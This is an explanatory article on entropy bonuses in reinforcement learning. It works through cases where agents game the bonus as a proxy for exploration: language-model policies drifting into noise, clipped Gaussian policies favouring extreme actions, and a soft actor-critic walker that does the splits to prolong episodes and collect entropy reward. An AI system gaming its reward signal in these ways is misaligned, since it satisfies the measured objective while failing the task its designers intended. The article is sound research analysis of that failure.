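# Entropy bonuses as a gameable proxy for exploration in reinforcement learning

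## What an entropy bonus is and what it is meant to buy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation (a state), takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Since an agent learns only from the actions it tries, designers want it to keep trying different ones. One of the oldest and easiest ways to encourage this is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that grows as the agent's choice of action becomes less predictable. This randomness is easy to measure, but the exploration that designers want is much harder to measure, and an agent can act very randomly while exploring little.

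### Policies, updates and entropy

The agent's rule for acting is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities. Policy-gradient methods train that network directly. The agent acts for a while, the algorithm checks what each action led to, and it then shifts the network's weights in the direction

A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

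Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely. The advantage A is the total reward that followed the action minus a baseline, such as the average total the agent expects from that state. The update therefore raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

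H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

A policy that chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be zero if the policy always chose the same action, and would reach its maximum of ln 4, about 1.39, if all four were equally likely. Since e^0.94 is about 2.6, this policy is roughly as unpredictable as a uniform choice among 2.6 actions. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so giving the 0.7 to the worst action instead of the best leaves it at 0.94.

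When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the entropy is an integral instead of a sum and can be negative. The policy is then often a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its width σ.

### Why training on reward uses up entropy

Suppose that the action with probability 0.7 earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn nothing. The average reward is then 0.7, so that action has an advantage of +0.3 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.7. The network holds one score per action and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, exponentiating and then normalising them. One averaged update with a step size of 1 raises the rewarded action's probability to about 0.76 and lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.83. Further updates push the entropy towards zero.

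Entropy can rise for a while before it falls. If one of the actions with probability 0.1 is the rewarded one, the first update raises the entropy to 0.98, because probability moves from the most likely action to an unlikely one. The rewarded action then becomes the most likely, and the entropy falls.

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that, to a first approximation, entropy falls when advantages and log-probabilities correlate positively. This means that the actions a policy already prefers also tend to bring higher returns, which is usually true of a policy with some competence. They do not treat the fall as a malfunction, since a finite decision problem always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. The fall is a problem when it happens too early, because the agent stops sampling the alternatives and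 so gets no evidence that one of them was better.

This worry dates back to at least 1992, when Williams, who introduced the REINFORCE family of policy-gradient algorithms, discussed a simple two-action learner that always ends up committed to a single action. On average, it moves towards the better action at every point, but it can still lock onto the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can hit the left barrier first even if it drifts to the right.

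Researchers now call the severe form of this "entropy collapse", in which policy entropy drops to near zero and the policy hardly tries anything new. In language models, Petrenko and colleagues describe it as training that narrows the model around solutions it already found likely, at the expense of correct but rarer ones. The model's single answers improve, but the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is right (pass@k) suffers. Part of the cause is implementation. Several updates on the same batch of samples amplify the fall in entropy, and so does rounding the log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format, which makes it harder for training to make unlikely actions more probable. Petrenko and colleagues also found that the entropy a training run had accumulated up to a given checkpoint correlated with test accuracy there, while runs that differed in entropy only over the last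 steps scored about the same. This correlation doesn't show whether raising entropy by some other means would help as much.

### The bonus and its coefficient

The obvious remedy is to put entropy into the objective:

expected reward + β × policy entropy

The entropy coefficient β sets how much task reward one nat of entropy is worth. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) derives the policy that maximises the combined objective, task reward plus β times entropy, when there is only one state. This optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the action's average reward. If two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0, it picks the better one 99.995 per cent of the time when β = 0.1, but only 73 per cent of the time when β = 1.

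Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel treat 0.01 as the usual setting for their Atari video games. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) points out that the ordinary objective returns as β shrinks to zero. At any β above zero, training generally aims at a policy that compromises between the task and the bonus.

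### Loss term and entropy reward

The term "entropy bonus" refers to two different methods. The simpler one, an entropy loss term, adds β∇H(π(·|s)) to the update at each state the agent visits, which makes the policy more uniform there. It doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where it can act randomly. The other, an entropy reward, adds βH to the reward at every step. Since the agent is trained to maximise the sum of future rewards, it learns to take future entropy into account as well.

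An agent is in a corridor with a door at each end. The room on the left has one button and the room on the right has ten, and none of the buttons does anything. An entropy term in the loss evens out the agent's choice among the ten buttons if it goes right, but gives it no reason to go there. Entropy added to the reward does, because the agent then receives up to β ln 10, about 2.3β, for every step it spends in the right-hand room.

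Schulman, Chen and Abbeel call the loss term the "naive" version and the entropy reward the "proper" one, because only the entropy reward yields a correct gradient for reward plus entropy summed over time. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) call the two "entropy cost" and "entropy reward", and they warn against treating the cost as a one-step reward. Even a one-step reward depends on the next state, so it can favour one action over another, whereas the cost acts on the distribution as a whole and favours no action.

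The entropy reward is the mathematically proper form, but it does not necessarily work better in practice than the loss term. On Atari games, with β = 0.01 and 320 million frames of training, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel found that the entropy reward performed about the same as the loss term, or possibly better. They used settings tuned for the loss term, so the comparison may understate how well the entropy reward can perform. However, with three random seeds, the experiment was unlikely to detect a small difference in either direction.

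### A short history of the idea

The bonus comes from work on function optimisation, where a learner searches for the highest value of a function by sampling inputs. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested variants of REINFORCE on such problems. One variant, which also sought to maximise entropy, did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks. According to Williams, the entropy term was part of the reward signal. These problems had no sequence of states, so the difference between a loss term and an entropy reward did not yet arise.

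Deep reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea as a loss term. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel, and added the policy's entropy to its objective with a weight β. They reported that this improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to poor deterministic policies, and they credited Williams and Peng. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, presented PPO, which limits how much the objective gains from moving the policy far in one round of updates. PPO became a standard method, and its general objective can include an entropy bonus "to ensure sufficient exploration". They did not use the bonus when they compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks. The policies there were bell curves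 with adjustable widths, which supplied some randomness without a bonus.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gave entropy a much larger role by including it in the reward, so that the agent aims to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as it can. A good entropy coefficient is hard to guess in advance, so the method can also tune it. The designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm lowers the coefficient when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. The coefficient typically starts high and falls over training.

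The stated reason for using an entropy bonus has changed little. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the bonus spreads probability over actions, "which improves exploration". *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a bonus "can encourage exploration".

### Random actions, coverage and reward

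"Exploration" in these accounts can mean at least three things. The first is randomness in the agent's actions. The second is coverage, meaning that over many attempts the agent reaches many different states or, for a language model, many different solutions. In the third sense, people infer exploration from a higher final reward than the agent would otherwise have reached. The bonus uses H(π), which measures only the randomness of actions, not which states the agent has reached or how much reward it earned.

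A highly random policy can still cover little ground. An agent that moves along a line of cells by stepping left or right on a fair coin flip has the highest possible entropy, ln 2 per step, but after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 cells from where it started. If it always stepped right, it would have zero entropy and reach 100 new cells. Independent random steps tend to cancel out, and reaching a distant place often takes a long run of consistent ones.

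Yu and colleagues summarise an argument for still expecting randomness and coverage to go together. A policy that acts randomly in a state has probably had little training there, so an agent drawn to high-entropy states is drawn to unfamiliar ones. This is reasonable early in training, when a new network spreads its probabilities widely and experience sharpens them. But it assumes that high entropy comes from inexperience. Once entropy earns reward, an agent can also stay random in a state it knows well to collect that reward, so high entropy no longer reliably indicates an unfamiliar state.

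The link between the bonus and final reward is no firmer. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compared a standard value-learning method on Atari with two entropy-regularised variants. The variant with an entropy bonus seemed to do a bit better than the standard method. The other variant differed from it only in subtracting a constant from the reward at each step, and it did worse than the standard method. A constant cannot change how much one policy's randomness is worth relative to another's at a given state, but it does change how attractive long episodes are, and they concluded that the benefit may have come from this constant difference. They ran each game only twice, so the result is only a hint. More recently, *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports Atari experiments in which several new actor-critic methods still performed well without entropy terms, while an existing discrete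 version of soft actor-critic did not. Giving the new methods ten policy-optimisation steps instead of one also raised their policies' entropy without a bonus. A better optimiser may therefore provide some of the benefits that practitioners credit to the bonus.

### A benefit that is not exploration

Entropy can also help for a reason that has little to do with exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) built a test that required no exploration. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid, with a good reward at one corner and a smaller one at another. Always going down is optimal, and always going right is a decent second best. The researchers calculated the gradient exactly from the rules of the grid instead of estimating it from the agent's experience, so every update accounted for the consequences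 of every action, whether or not an agent would have tried it.

About 25 per cent of random starting points still ended at the lesser reward, but none did with an entropy reward that faded over the course of training. They explain this by treating expected reward as a landscape over the network's weights, which training tries to climb. The landscape is almost flat around the policy that goes right, and a valley of poor policies separates that policy from the better solution. With entropy added, many directions out of the flat region lead upwards, and along the line they examined, a smooth path connected the two solutions through a more random policy.

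They then ran experiments on simulated robots, setting the width σ of the policy by hand and using no entropy bonus. For Hopper and Walker, two legged robots, wider policies learned faster and tolerated a learning rate ten times larger (at σ = 1, compared with σ = 0.1). The final policies earned two to eight times as much reward, measured with the randomness turned off. In HalfCheetah, a similar-looking task, the width made little difference to the final result. Each setting had five random seeds, and Ahmed and colleagues caution against fine-grained conclusions. The experiments are evidence that randomness can help, but they do not test whether an agent rewarded for randomness will produce the helpful kind.

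The grid result is the stronger one. It is a good reason to use entropy bonuses, but it also means that an improvement in the final score does not show that the bonus widened the search.

### Language models and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent interest in policy entropy comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model trains on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows up to 11.5 nats of entropy at every step, so entropy can rise uncontrollably as well as collapse. The reward usually comes only at the end, after the program checks the answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several answers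 to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get each answer's advantage, which it applies to every token in that answer. When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training needs a mix of correct and wrong answers to the same question, which is why entropy collapse is harmful here and why a bonus for varied tokens looks like an attractive fix.

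### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart had monetary policy in mind, where a statistical regularity tends to break down when a central bank tries to use it for control. The same pattern appears wherever someone optimises a proxy for a target that is harder to measure. The two may move together until someone optimises the proxy, but optimisation then favours whatever raises the proxy most easily, even if the target doesn't change. An entropy bonus uses policy entropy as a proxy for its target, new behaviour worth learning from. Degenerate entropy is randomness that raises policy entropy without producing more of that behaviour, such as random presses of the ten dead buttons at the end of the corridor.

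## Two cases worked out by hand: one right answer among many, and a clipped random action

The amount of useful behaviour an entropy bonus displaces depends on β, and two small problems make that amount easy to calculate. In the first, an agent chooses from a list of actions, as a language model chooses tokens. In the second, it sets a continuous quantity, and the machine clips values that are too large.

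### One right action among many

An agent chooses once among K actions. One of them gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. If p is the probability of the right action, the objective is p + βH.

To find the best policy, move a sliver of probability from action b to action a. Per unit moved, the expected reward changes by r(a) − r(b) and the entropy changes by ln π(b) − ln π(a). At the optimum no such move helps, so the two effects cancel:

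r(a) − r(b) = β [ln π(a) − ln π(b)]

Rearranging gives π(a)/π(b) = exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). This is the rule from Schulman, Chen and Abbeel that probability is proportional to exp(r/β). The right action is therefore e^(1/β) times as likely as any single wrong one, however many wrong ones there are. Their number matters when they are added up:

p = e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + K − 1)

With β = 0.1, the right action is 22,026 times as likely as each wrong one. If there are nine wrong actions, the probability p of choosing the right one is 99.96 per cent. If there are 149,999, roughly the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, p falls to 12.8 per cent.

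| β | 10 actions | 1,000 actions | 150,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 95.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 12.9% | 0.1% |

In the bottom right of this table, with 150,000 actions and β = 0.1, the optimal policy has an entropy of 10.8 nats. It earns 0.13 in reward and 1.08 in bonus, for a total of 1.21, while a policy that always picks the right action earns exactly 1. The noisy policy scores higher on the designer's objective, so training that produces it has worked correctly.

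The right action is still by far the most likely single action, so an agent that stopped sampling and always took its most likely action would be right every time. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* to propose training first with the bonus and then without it. They prove that this works for a one-step problem like this one, although their bound on the length of the first stage grows like e^(1/β). They also prove that, with exact gradients, training with the bonus approaches its own optimum exponentially fast, whereas plain policy gradient closes the gap to the best policy no faster than 1/t after t updates. So the bonus can speed up training considerably, but it biases the policy that training converges to. Mei and colleagues add that the bonus encourages exploration without accounting for what the agent does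 not yet know. In the example, a wrong action that the agent has tried a million times gets the same bonus as one it has never tried.

Having m right actions instead of one multiplies the odds of success by roughly m. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, ran a test of this kind with 100,000 actions. The entropy bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when one or five were. This matches the direction of the formula, though the test used a synthetic problem rather than a language model.

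### Where the bonus pushes

The optimum is where training would end if it ran for long enough. The gradient determines how it gets there. In a softmax policy, raising the score (or logit) z of action k increases its probability at the rate π(k)(1 − π(k)) and takes the difference from the other actions in proportion to their probabilities. Substituting these changes into the entropy formula gives

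∂H/∂z(k) = −π(k) [ln π(k) + H]

Wang, Xie and colleagues derive this expression in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) and point out that its sign changes at π(k) = e^(−H). The bonus lowers the scores of actions more likely than this and raises the scores of less likely ones. In the earlier four-action policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39. The push is −0.41 on the likely action's score and +0.14 on each of the others.

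As an action's probability π(k) goes to zero, the bonus's push on that action's score also goes to zero, because π(k) multiplies the bracket. This happens even though −ln π(k) is largest for the least likely actions. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bonus as pushing hardest on those actions, but notes that its analysis concerns probabilities and leaves out the step from probabilities to the actual update. The paper also reports how common such actions are in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. On average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in its vocabulary have a probability above one in a million.

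An entropy bonus makes unlikely actions more probable mainly by lowering the score of the likely one. Take a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens in which the right token has probability 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01 equally. The entropy gradient is −0.163 for the right token's score and about +0.000001 for each of the others. An update with β and the step size both set to 1 therefore lowers the right token's score by 0.163 and barely changes the other scores. After the softmax, the other tokens' combined probability rises from 1 per cent to about 1.18 per cent.

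The task reward pushes the other way. Its gradient on the right token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 here. The entropy gradient on the same score is

−p(1 − p) · ln[(K − 1) p/(1 − p)]

or 16.5 times as large. At β = 0.1 the bonus therefore wins, by 0.0163 to 0.0099, and the policy becomes less accurate. Both forces weaken as p approaches 1, but the reward weakens faster. They balance when the logarithm equals 1/β, which is the exponential optimum again.

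These figures treat every score as a separate adjustable number. In a real network the scores share weights, so an update for one token also changes the scores of others. The gradient also explains why a bonus can look harmless for some time, since a tail that starts with very little probability grows from a very small base.

### A thousand tokens and one reward

Suppose a language model's answer has T = 1,000 tokens, the vocabulary has V = 150,000 tokens, and about e (2.7) tokens are acceptable at each position. The answer earns a reward of 1 if every token is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Using e keeps the arithmetic simple, because a uniform distribution over e tokens has an entropy of exactly 1 nat.

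If the objective adds up the entropies of all the tokens, the contest is between two kinds of answer. A correct but varied policy collects the reward of 1 plus a bonus of 1,000β. A policy that picks every token at random from the vocabulary has ln V = 11.92 nats per token and collects 11,920β. Noise is ahead once

β > 1 / [T (ln V − 1)] ≈ 0.00009

The exponential rule gives the same threshold. If a whole answer counts as one action, there are V^T actions, of which e^T are right, and noise takes more than half of the probability at this value of β. Shen gets the same threshold by proving an upper bound on the reward a policy can lose in a problem of this kind. The bonus contributes about 10,920β to that bound, and this contribution reaches 1, the entire reward, at the same β.

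If the objective averages the token entropies instead, the random policy receives 11.92β and the correct policy receives 1 + β. The threshold is then about 0.09, which is 1,000 times higher.

When the answer is long, the success rate changes very abruptly at the threshold. With summed entropies, the logarithm of the odds of success is 1/β − 10,918. At β = 0.000091 this is about +71, and the optimal policy practically always succeeds. At β = 0.000092 it is about −49, and the optimal policy practically always fails. The change is more gradual in the one-token problem, where raising β from 0.07 to 0.1 lowers the success rate from 91 per cent to 12.8 per cent.

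The number of acceptable tokens hardly affects the threshold for summed entropies, which would rise only to 0.00014 with 100 of them at each position instead of e. Length matters much more, since doubling T halves the threshold. The most questionable assumption is that a single bad token ruins the answer, because a model can sometimes correct a mistake. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *TRE* when they write the chance of a coherent answer as (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the probability that leaks to invalid tokens at each step. If ε is 0.1 per cent, that chance is 90 per cent over 100 tokens but only 37 per cent over 1,000. If models often recover from bad tokens, the true figures are higher.

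### How dividing by length hides a sum

Averaging the entropy makes the bonus 1,000 times safer only if the reward part of the loss keeps its full size, and in GRPO it does not. Wang and colleagues write the GRPO objective as a sum over all the tokens in a group of answers, divided by the number of tokens. When every answer has T tokens, this divides each answer's reward part by T.

Before that division, the reward part of the update follows the gradient of the expected reward. After it, and with an averaged bonus added, the update is

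(1/T) · ∇[expected reward] + β · (1/T) · ∇[sum of token entropies]

Both parts carry the factor 1/T. It can be taken outside, where it only changes the size of the step:

(1/T) · ∇[expected reward + β × sum of token entropies]

This is the summed case, in which noise becomes the better-scoring policy once β exceeds 0.00009. A designer who sets β = 0.01 and sees an average in the code may believe that the bonus is nine times too weak for this to happen, when it is about 110 times the threshold. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards shifts the threshold somewhat. With two of eight answers correct, for example, it makes the reward part 2.3 times larger, which is small next to the factor of 1,000 between the averaged and summed thresholds.

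The low threshold does not mean that training must end in noise as soon as β exceeds 0.00009. It assumes that the update takes account of all the entropy that becomes available after a wrong turn. One bad token forfeits the reward, after which the model might as well choose every later token at random and collect the bonus for each. An entropy reward gives credit for this. An entropy loss term does not, because it compares the reward at stake with the entropy of a single position. (The gradient of the summed entropy above then means only its direct effect at each position.)

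With a loss term, a correct policy in this example can stay stable until β is a little below 0.05. It fails there because rare slips add up and lower the chance that the rest of the answer will succeed, which leaves earlier tokens with less reward to offset the bonus. A policy that outputs noise is also stable at any β above zero, because once correct answers are too rare to turn up in a sample, no reward opposes the bonus. Between 0.00009 and 0.05, the outcome therefore depends on where training starts and how noisy its updates are. Hu and colleagues show an actual collapse into noise at β = 0.05, but a hand calculation cannot predict the exact value at which a given model will fail.

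### A random action that the machine clips

A Gaussian policy for continuous actions draws each action from a bell curve with mean μ and width σ. Most machines accept only a limited range of actions, so the simulator replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The training code usually computes the entropy before this clipping.

The entropy of a Gaussian is

H = ln σ + ½ ln(2πe) = ln σ + 1.42

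The entropy rises by 1 nat for each unit increase in ln σ, so unlike the entropy of a choice among tokens, it has no maximum. Because rewards are bounded, the β ln σ term can outgrow any loss of reward, and the combined objective has no optimum for any β above zero.

In the table below, μ is 0. The last column measures the variety of the actions the machine actually carries out, as the entropy over ten equal bins from −1 to 1. The maximum is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

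| σ | Entropy before clipping (nats) | Actions inside the bounds | Entropy of executed actions, ten bins (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 95% | 2.22 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 68% | 2.17 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 26% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.72 | 8% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 0.8% | 0.74 |

As σ increases from 1 to 10, the entropy that earns the bonus rises from 1.42 to 3.72 nats, but the variety of executed actions falls by half. At σ = 10 the agent takes one of the two extreme actions 92 per cent of the time. As σ grows further, the agent gets closer to always using full force in one direction or the other, with equal probability.

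Whether σ grows without limit depends on the task. Suppose any action inside the bounds earns a reward of 1 and a clipped one earns 0. With β = 0.01, the reward and the bonus balance at σ ≈ 0.3, where 99.9 per cent of actions are inside. If σ rises a little above this, the lost reward pulls it back. But for large σ the share of actions inside is about 0.8/σ, so the pull weakens as σ grows, while the push from the bonus stays constant. Beyond σ ≈ 80 the bonus is stronger, and σ keeps growing. A policy that starts near σ = 0.3 is not pushed that far. The risk is greater in tasks where extreme actions lose little reward, because the pull is then weak from the start.

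Choosing randomly between extreme actions can sometimes be useful. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) compared ordinary Gaussian policies with policies that can choose only the largest actions. The extreme policies covered the most ground in a simple task of moving a point mass, and they learned faster on some tasks with rare rewards. When the tasks penalized large actions, the Gaussian policies earned more reward. The entropy bonus rewards a larger σ whether or not it helps.

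### Wide Gaussians in practice

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence for the effect in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*. They trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, using PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.001. With ordinary clipping, 87 to 89 per cent of muscle commands lay within 5 per cent of a limit.

They then replaced the clipping with tanh, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and compared training with and without the bonus. After 145 million steps, the average of ln σ was +0.88 (a width of about 2.4) with a bonus on the entropy before squeezing, and −0.69 (a width of about 0.5) with no bonus. With the bonus, 71 per cent of commands were near a limit, compared with 30 per cent without it. Return was also about 14 per cent lower with the bonus. Each condition had three random seeds, and the policy without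 a bonus had the highest return in every one.

This supports the calculation only in part. A width of 2.4 is large, but it does not show that σ grows without limit. In a second task, where a simulated dog learns to stand, σ fell late in training even with the bonus. It remained well above its level without the bonus (about 0.85 against 0.27), with almost no difference in return. He and colleagues conclude that the bonus raises σ relative to training without it, and that whether σ rises in absolute terms depends on the task.

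The hand calculation also assumes a mean of zero, but the trained means moved away from zero. In the clipped walking policy, 82 per cent of the means lay outside the permitted range, and 84 per cent of commands would still have been near a limit with σ set to zero. A bonus on the unclipped entropy does not directly push the mean in either direction. A large σ is therefore enough to cause extreme commands in that policy, but it is not the only cause.

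### Remedies for the clipped case

One remedy is to use a distribution that fits inside the bounds. *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) proposes the Beta distribution, which puts all its probability on a finite interval. On the range from −1 to 1 its entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, a value it reaches only when all actions are equally likely. The bonus can still make the agent too random, but it cannot reward actions that the machine will never carry out. When He and colleagues trained a Beta policy on the walking task with the same coefficient, 15 per cent of commands were near a limit, compared with the 10 per cent that a uniform policy would put there. With 80 muscles, the Beta policy's return was at least as high as those of the clipped Gaussians.

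Chou and colleagues give a different reason for the change, which is that the bounds introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on a legged robot that rides a skateboard, argues that this creates a feedback loop, in which a wider policy samples more actions out of bounds and the resulting gradient errors encourage still more of them. A proof by Fujita and Maeda in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) casts doubt on the bias. It shows that if the update uses the probability of the unclipped sample, its average is the correct gradient for the reward the agent receives. The constant push from the bonus can widen the policy even without this bias.

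Fujita and Maeda's method reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its mean. Every action beyond a limit has the same effect, so for those actions they replace the sample's probability density with the total probability beyond that limit. On ten simulated control tasks, with 50 seeds for each setting, the method mostly matched or improved on the usual estimator. It doesn't change the entropy bonus. If the code still measures entropy before clipping, increasing ln σ by 1 still adds 1 nat to the measured entropy.

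A more direct repair is to measure the entropy of the action after squeezing. With tanh this adds a correction for how strongly the function compresses each sample. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) notes that the correction penalises extreme actions and stops the entropy from growing without bound. He and colleagues give the new gradient with respect to ln σ:

1 − 2σ² E[sech² u]

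where u is the action before squeezing, E denotes the average and sech² is the slope of tanh. With a mean of zero this is already negative at σ = 1, so the bonus itself now resists a wider policy. It also pulls the mean towards the middle of the range.

In the walking task, this version cut the share of commands near a limit to 19 per cent, below the 30 per cent without any bonus, but its return was slightly lower than with no bonus. In the dog task it had the highest return of the three, again with three seeds each. The correction reliably changed which actions the policies took, but it did not reliably raise the reward across the two tasks.

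## The walking robot that did the splits to collect entropy

An agent can often influence how long an episode lasts. If it receives an entropy reward at every step, it collects more reward in a longer episode, whether or not it makes progress on the task. Yu and colleagues studied this effect in soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known method with an entropy reward. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot did the splits on the ground and stayed there until time ran out.

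### How soft actor-critic uses entropy

SAC trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The algorithm stores every step in a memory and trains both kinds on random samples from it. Because SAC reuses old experience, it often needs fewer steps than PPO, which must collect new samples for each round of updates.

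Entropy enters in two places. First, the algorithm adjusts the actor to raise the average of

Q(s, a) + βH(π(·|s))

Here entropy acts as a loss term. Second, the critic learns to predict

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) + βH(π(·|s′))]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and γ is a discount factor, usually 0.99, that makes distant rewards count for less. This is the entropy reward, which reaches earlier actions because each estimate of Q builds on the next one. When an episode ends, everything in the brackets is zero.

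*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* derives the automatic tuning of β from a constraint. The agent must maximise task reward while keeping its average entropy at or above the target, and β is the multiplier that enforces this. Because the constraint applies only to the average, the policy's entropy can fall below the target in some states if it is higher in others. The default target is −1 nat for each dimension of the action. If actions run from −1 to 1, this is as random as a uniform choice from about 18 per cent of the range. A new policy is usually much more random than that, so β falls during training.

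### The five-node chain

Yu and colleagues first tested SAC on a row of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end, and the episode finishes when it reaches the right end. The agent loses 0.05 reward for every step before that. The action is a number between −1 and 1. Values of 0.8 or higher move the agent right, and lower values move it left.

With β fixed at 0.2, the agent earns an entropy bonus of 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14 per step by acting uniformly at random. After the step penalty, it gains about 0.09 for every step in which it acts randomly and doesn't finish.

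The agent can keep this up for a long time, because a random action moves it right only one time in ten. Acting randomly throughout, it would take about 9,200 steps on average to reach the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards it collects this way total nearly 9. Going straight to the end gives a total below −1, because the agent must keep its actions within a tenth of the range. Its entropy is then at most ln 0.2, or −1.6 nats, which at β = 0.2 subtracts another 0.32 per step.

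The experiment matched this calculation. Over nine random seeds, SAC with a fixed β made almost no progress, while the critic's estimate of future reward kept rising. When the algorithm tuned β from a starting value of 0.2, SAC eventually finished every time, but it needed more training than versions without the problem. Unless the policy becomes less random, finishing gives a higher return than continuing only when β falls below about 0.07, because the entropy reward is then smaller than the step penalty.

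Yu and colleagues then removed the ending, so the agent could stay at the right-hand node, where steps carry no penalty, and keep collecting entropy as it would anywhere else. SAC with a tuned β and the alternatives now all reached the best possible result. This is good evidence that the ending caused the trouble, since the rest of the task was the same. The entropy reward could also have improved exploration in this version, but no such benefit appeared.

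### The bipedal walker

The walking task comes from a standard set of test problems. A two-legged robot earns up to 300 points by moving forward over uneven ground to a distant goal. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends.

The robot controls four joint motors, so a uniformly random policy has an entropy of 4 ln 2, or about 2.8 nats. At the starting β of 1, this adds about 2.8 to the reward at each step. The training code rescaled the task reward and clipped it to between −5 and 5, so the entropy reward was comparatively large early in training.

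Just after 1 million training steps, most episodes began to run to the limit of 1,600 steps. The robot was doing the splits, a stable pose in which it could collect entropy without falling. The entropy reward faded at about 1.2 million steps as β fell. Yu and colleagues examined a policy saved at 2 million steps, the equivalent of 500 full-length episodes later, and found it still failing in this way for almost no entropy reward.

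A falling β may have slowed the recovery. Yu and colleagues point out that by the time the entropy reward has vanished, β is too small to support much exploration, and the policy may be stuck in a local optimum. The agent then has little reward for staying there, but it rarely tries the actions that would let it escape.

The entropy reward was probably not the only reason for the splits, because a robot that stays on the ground also avoids the 100-point penalty. Yu and colleagues report that the versions without an inflated entropy reward left this behaviour quickly, which implies that they went through it too. The entropy reward made it last much longer. The description of the pose comes from one saved policy, so we can't tell from it how many runs ended up in the splits. The learning curves cover nine seeds and show that SAC learned more slowly and had a much lower score after 5 million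 steps.

### Reward that stops when the episode ends

Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. The entropy reward raises the value of every step before the episode ends, but the value after the end stays at zero. Even if the agent received the same entropy reward in every state, it would have a reason to avoid ending the episode. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel's Atari comparison had suggested a similar effect.

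In these experiments, the critic treats a timeout as an interruption rather than the end of the task, so it still counts the rewards the agent would have earned afterwards. The robot in the splits therefore had no final step after which its entropy reward would stop.

The entropy bonus can also become a penalty. When the entropy of a continuous action is negative, the agent loses reward at every step and has a reason to finish early, even if the task rewards it for staying alive. Changing the units of the action can be enough to change the sign. A uniform choice between −1 and 1 has an entropy of +0.69 nats, but the same choice rescaled to run from −0.25 to 0.25 has an entropy of −0.69 nats.

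### Centring the entropy reward or removing it

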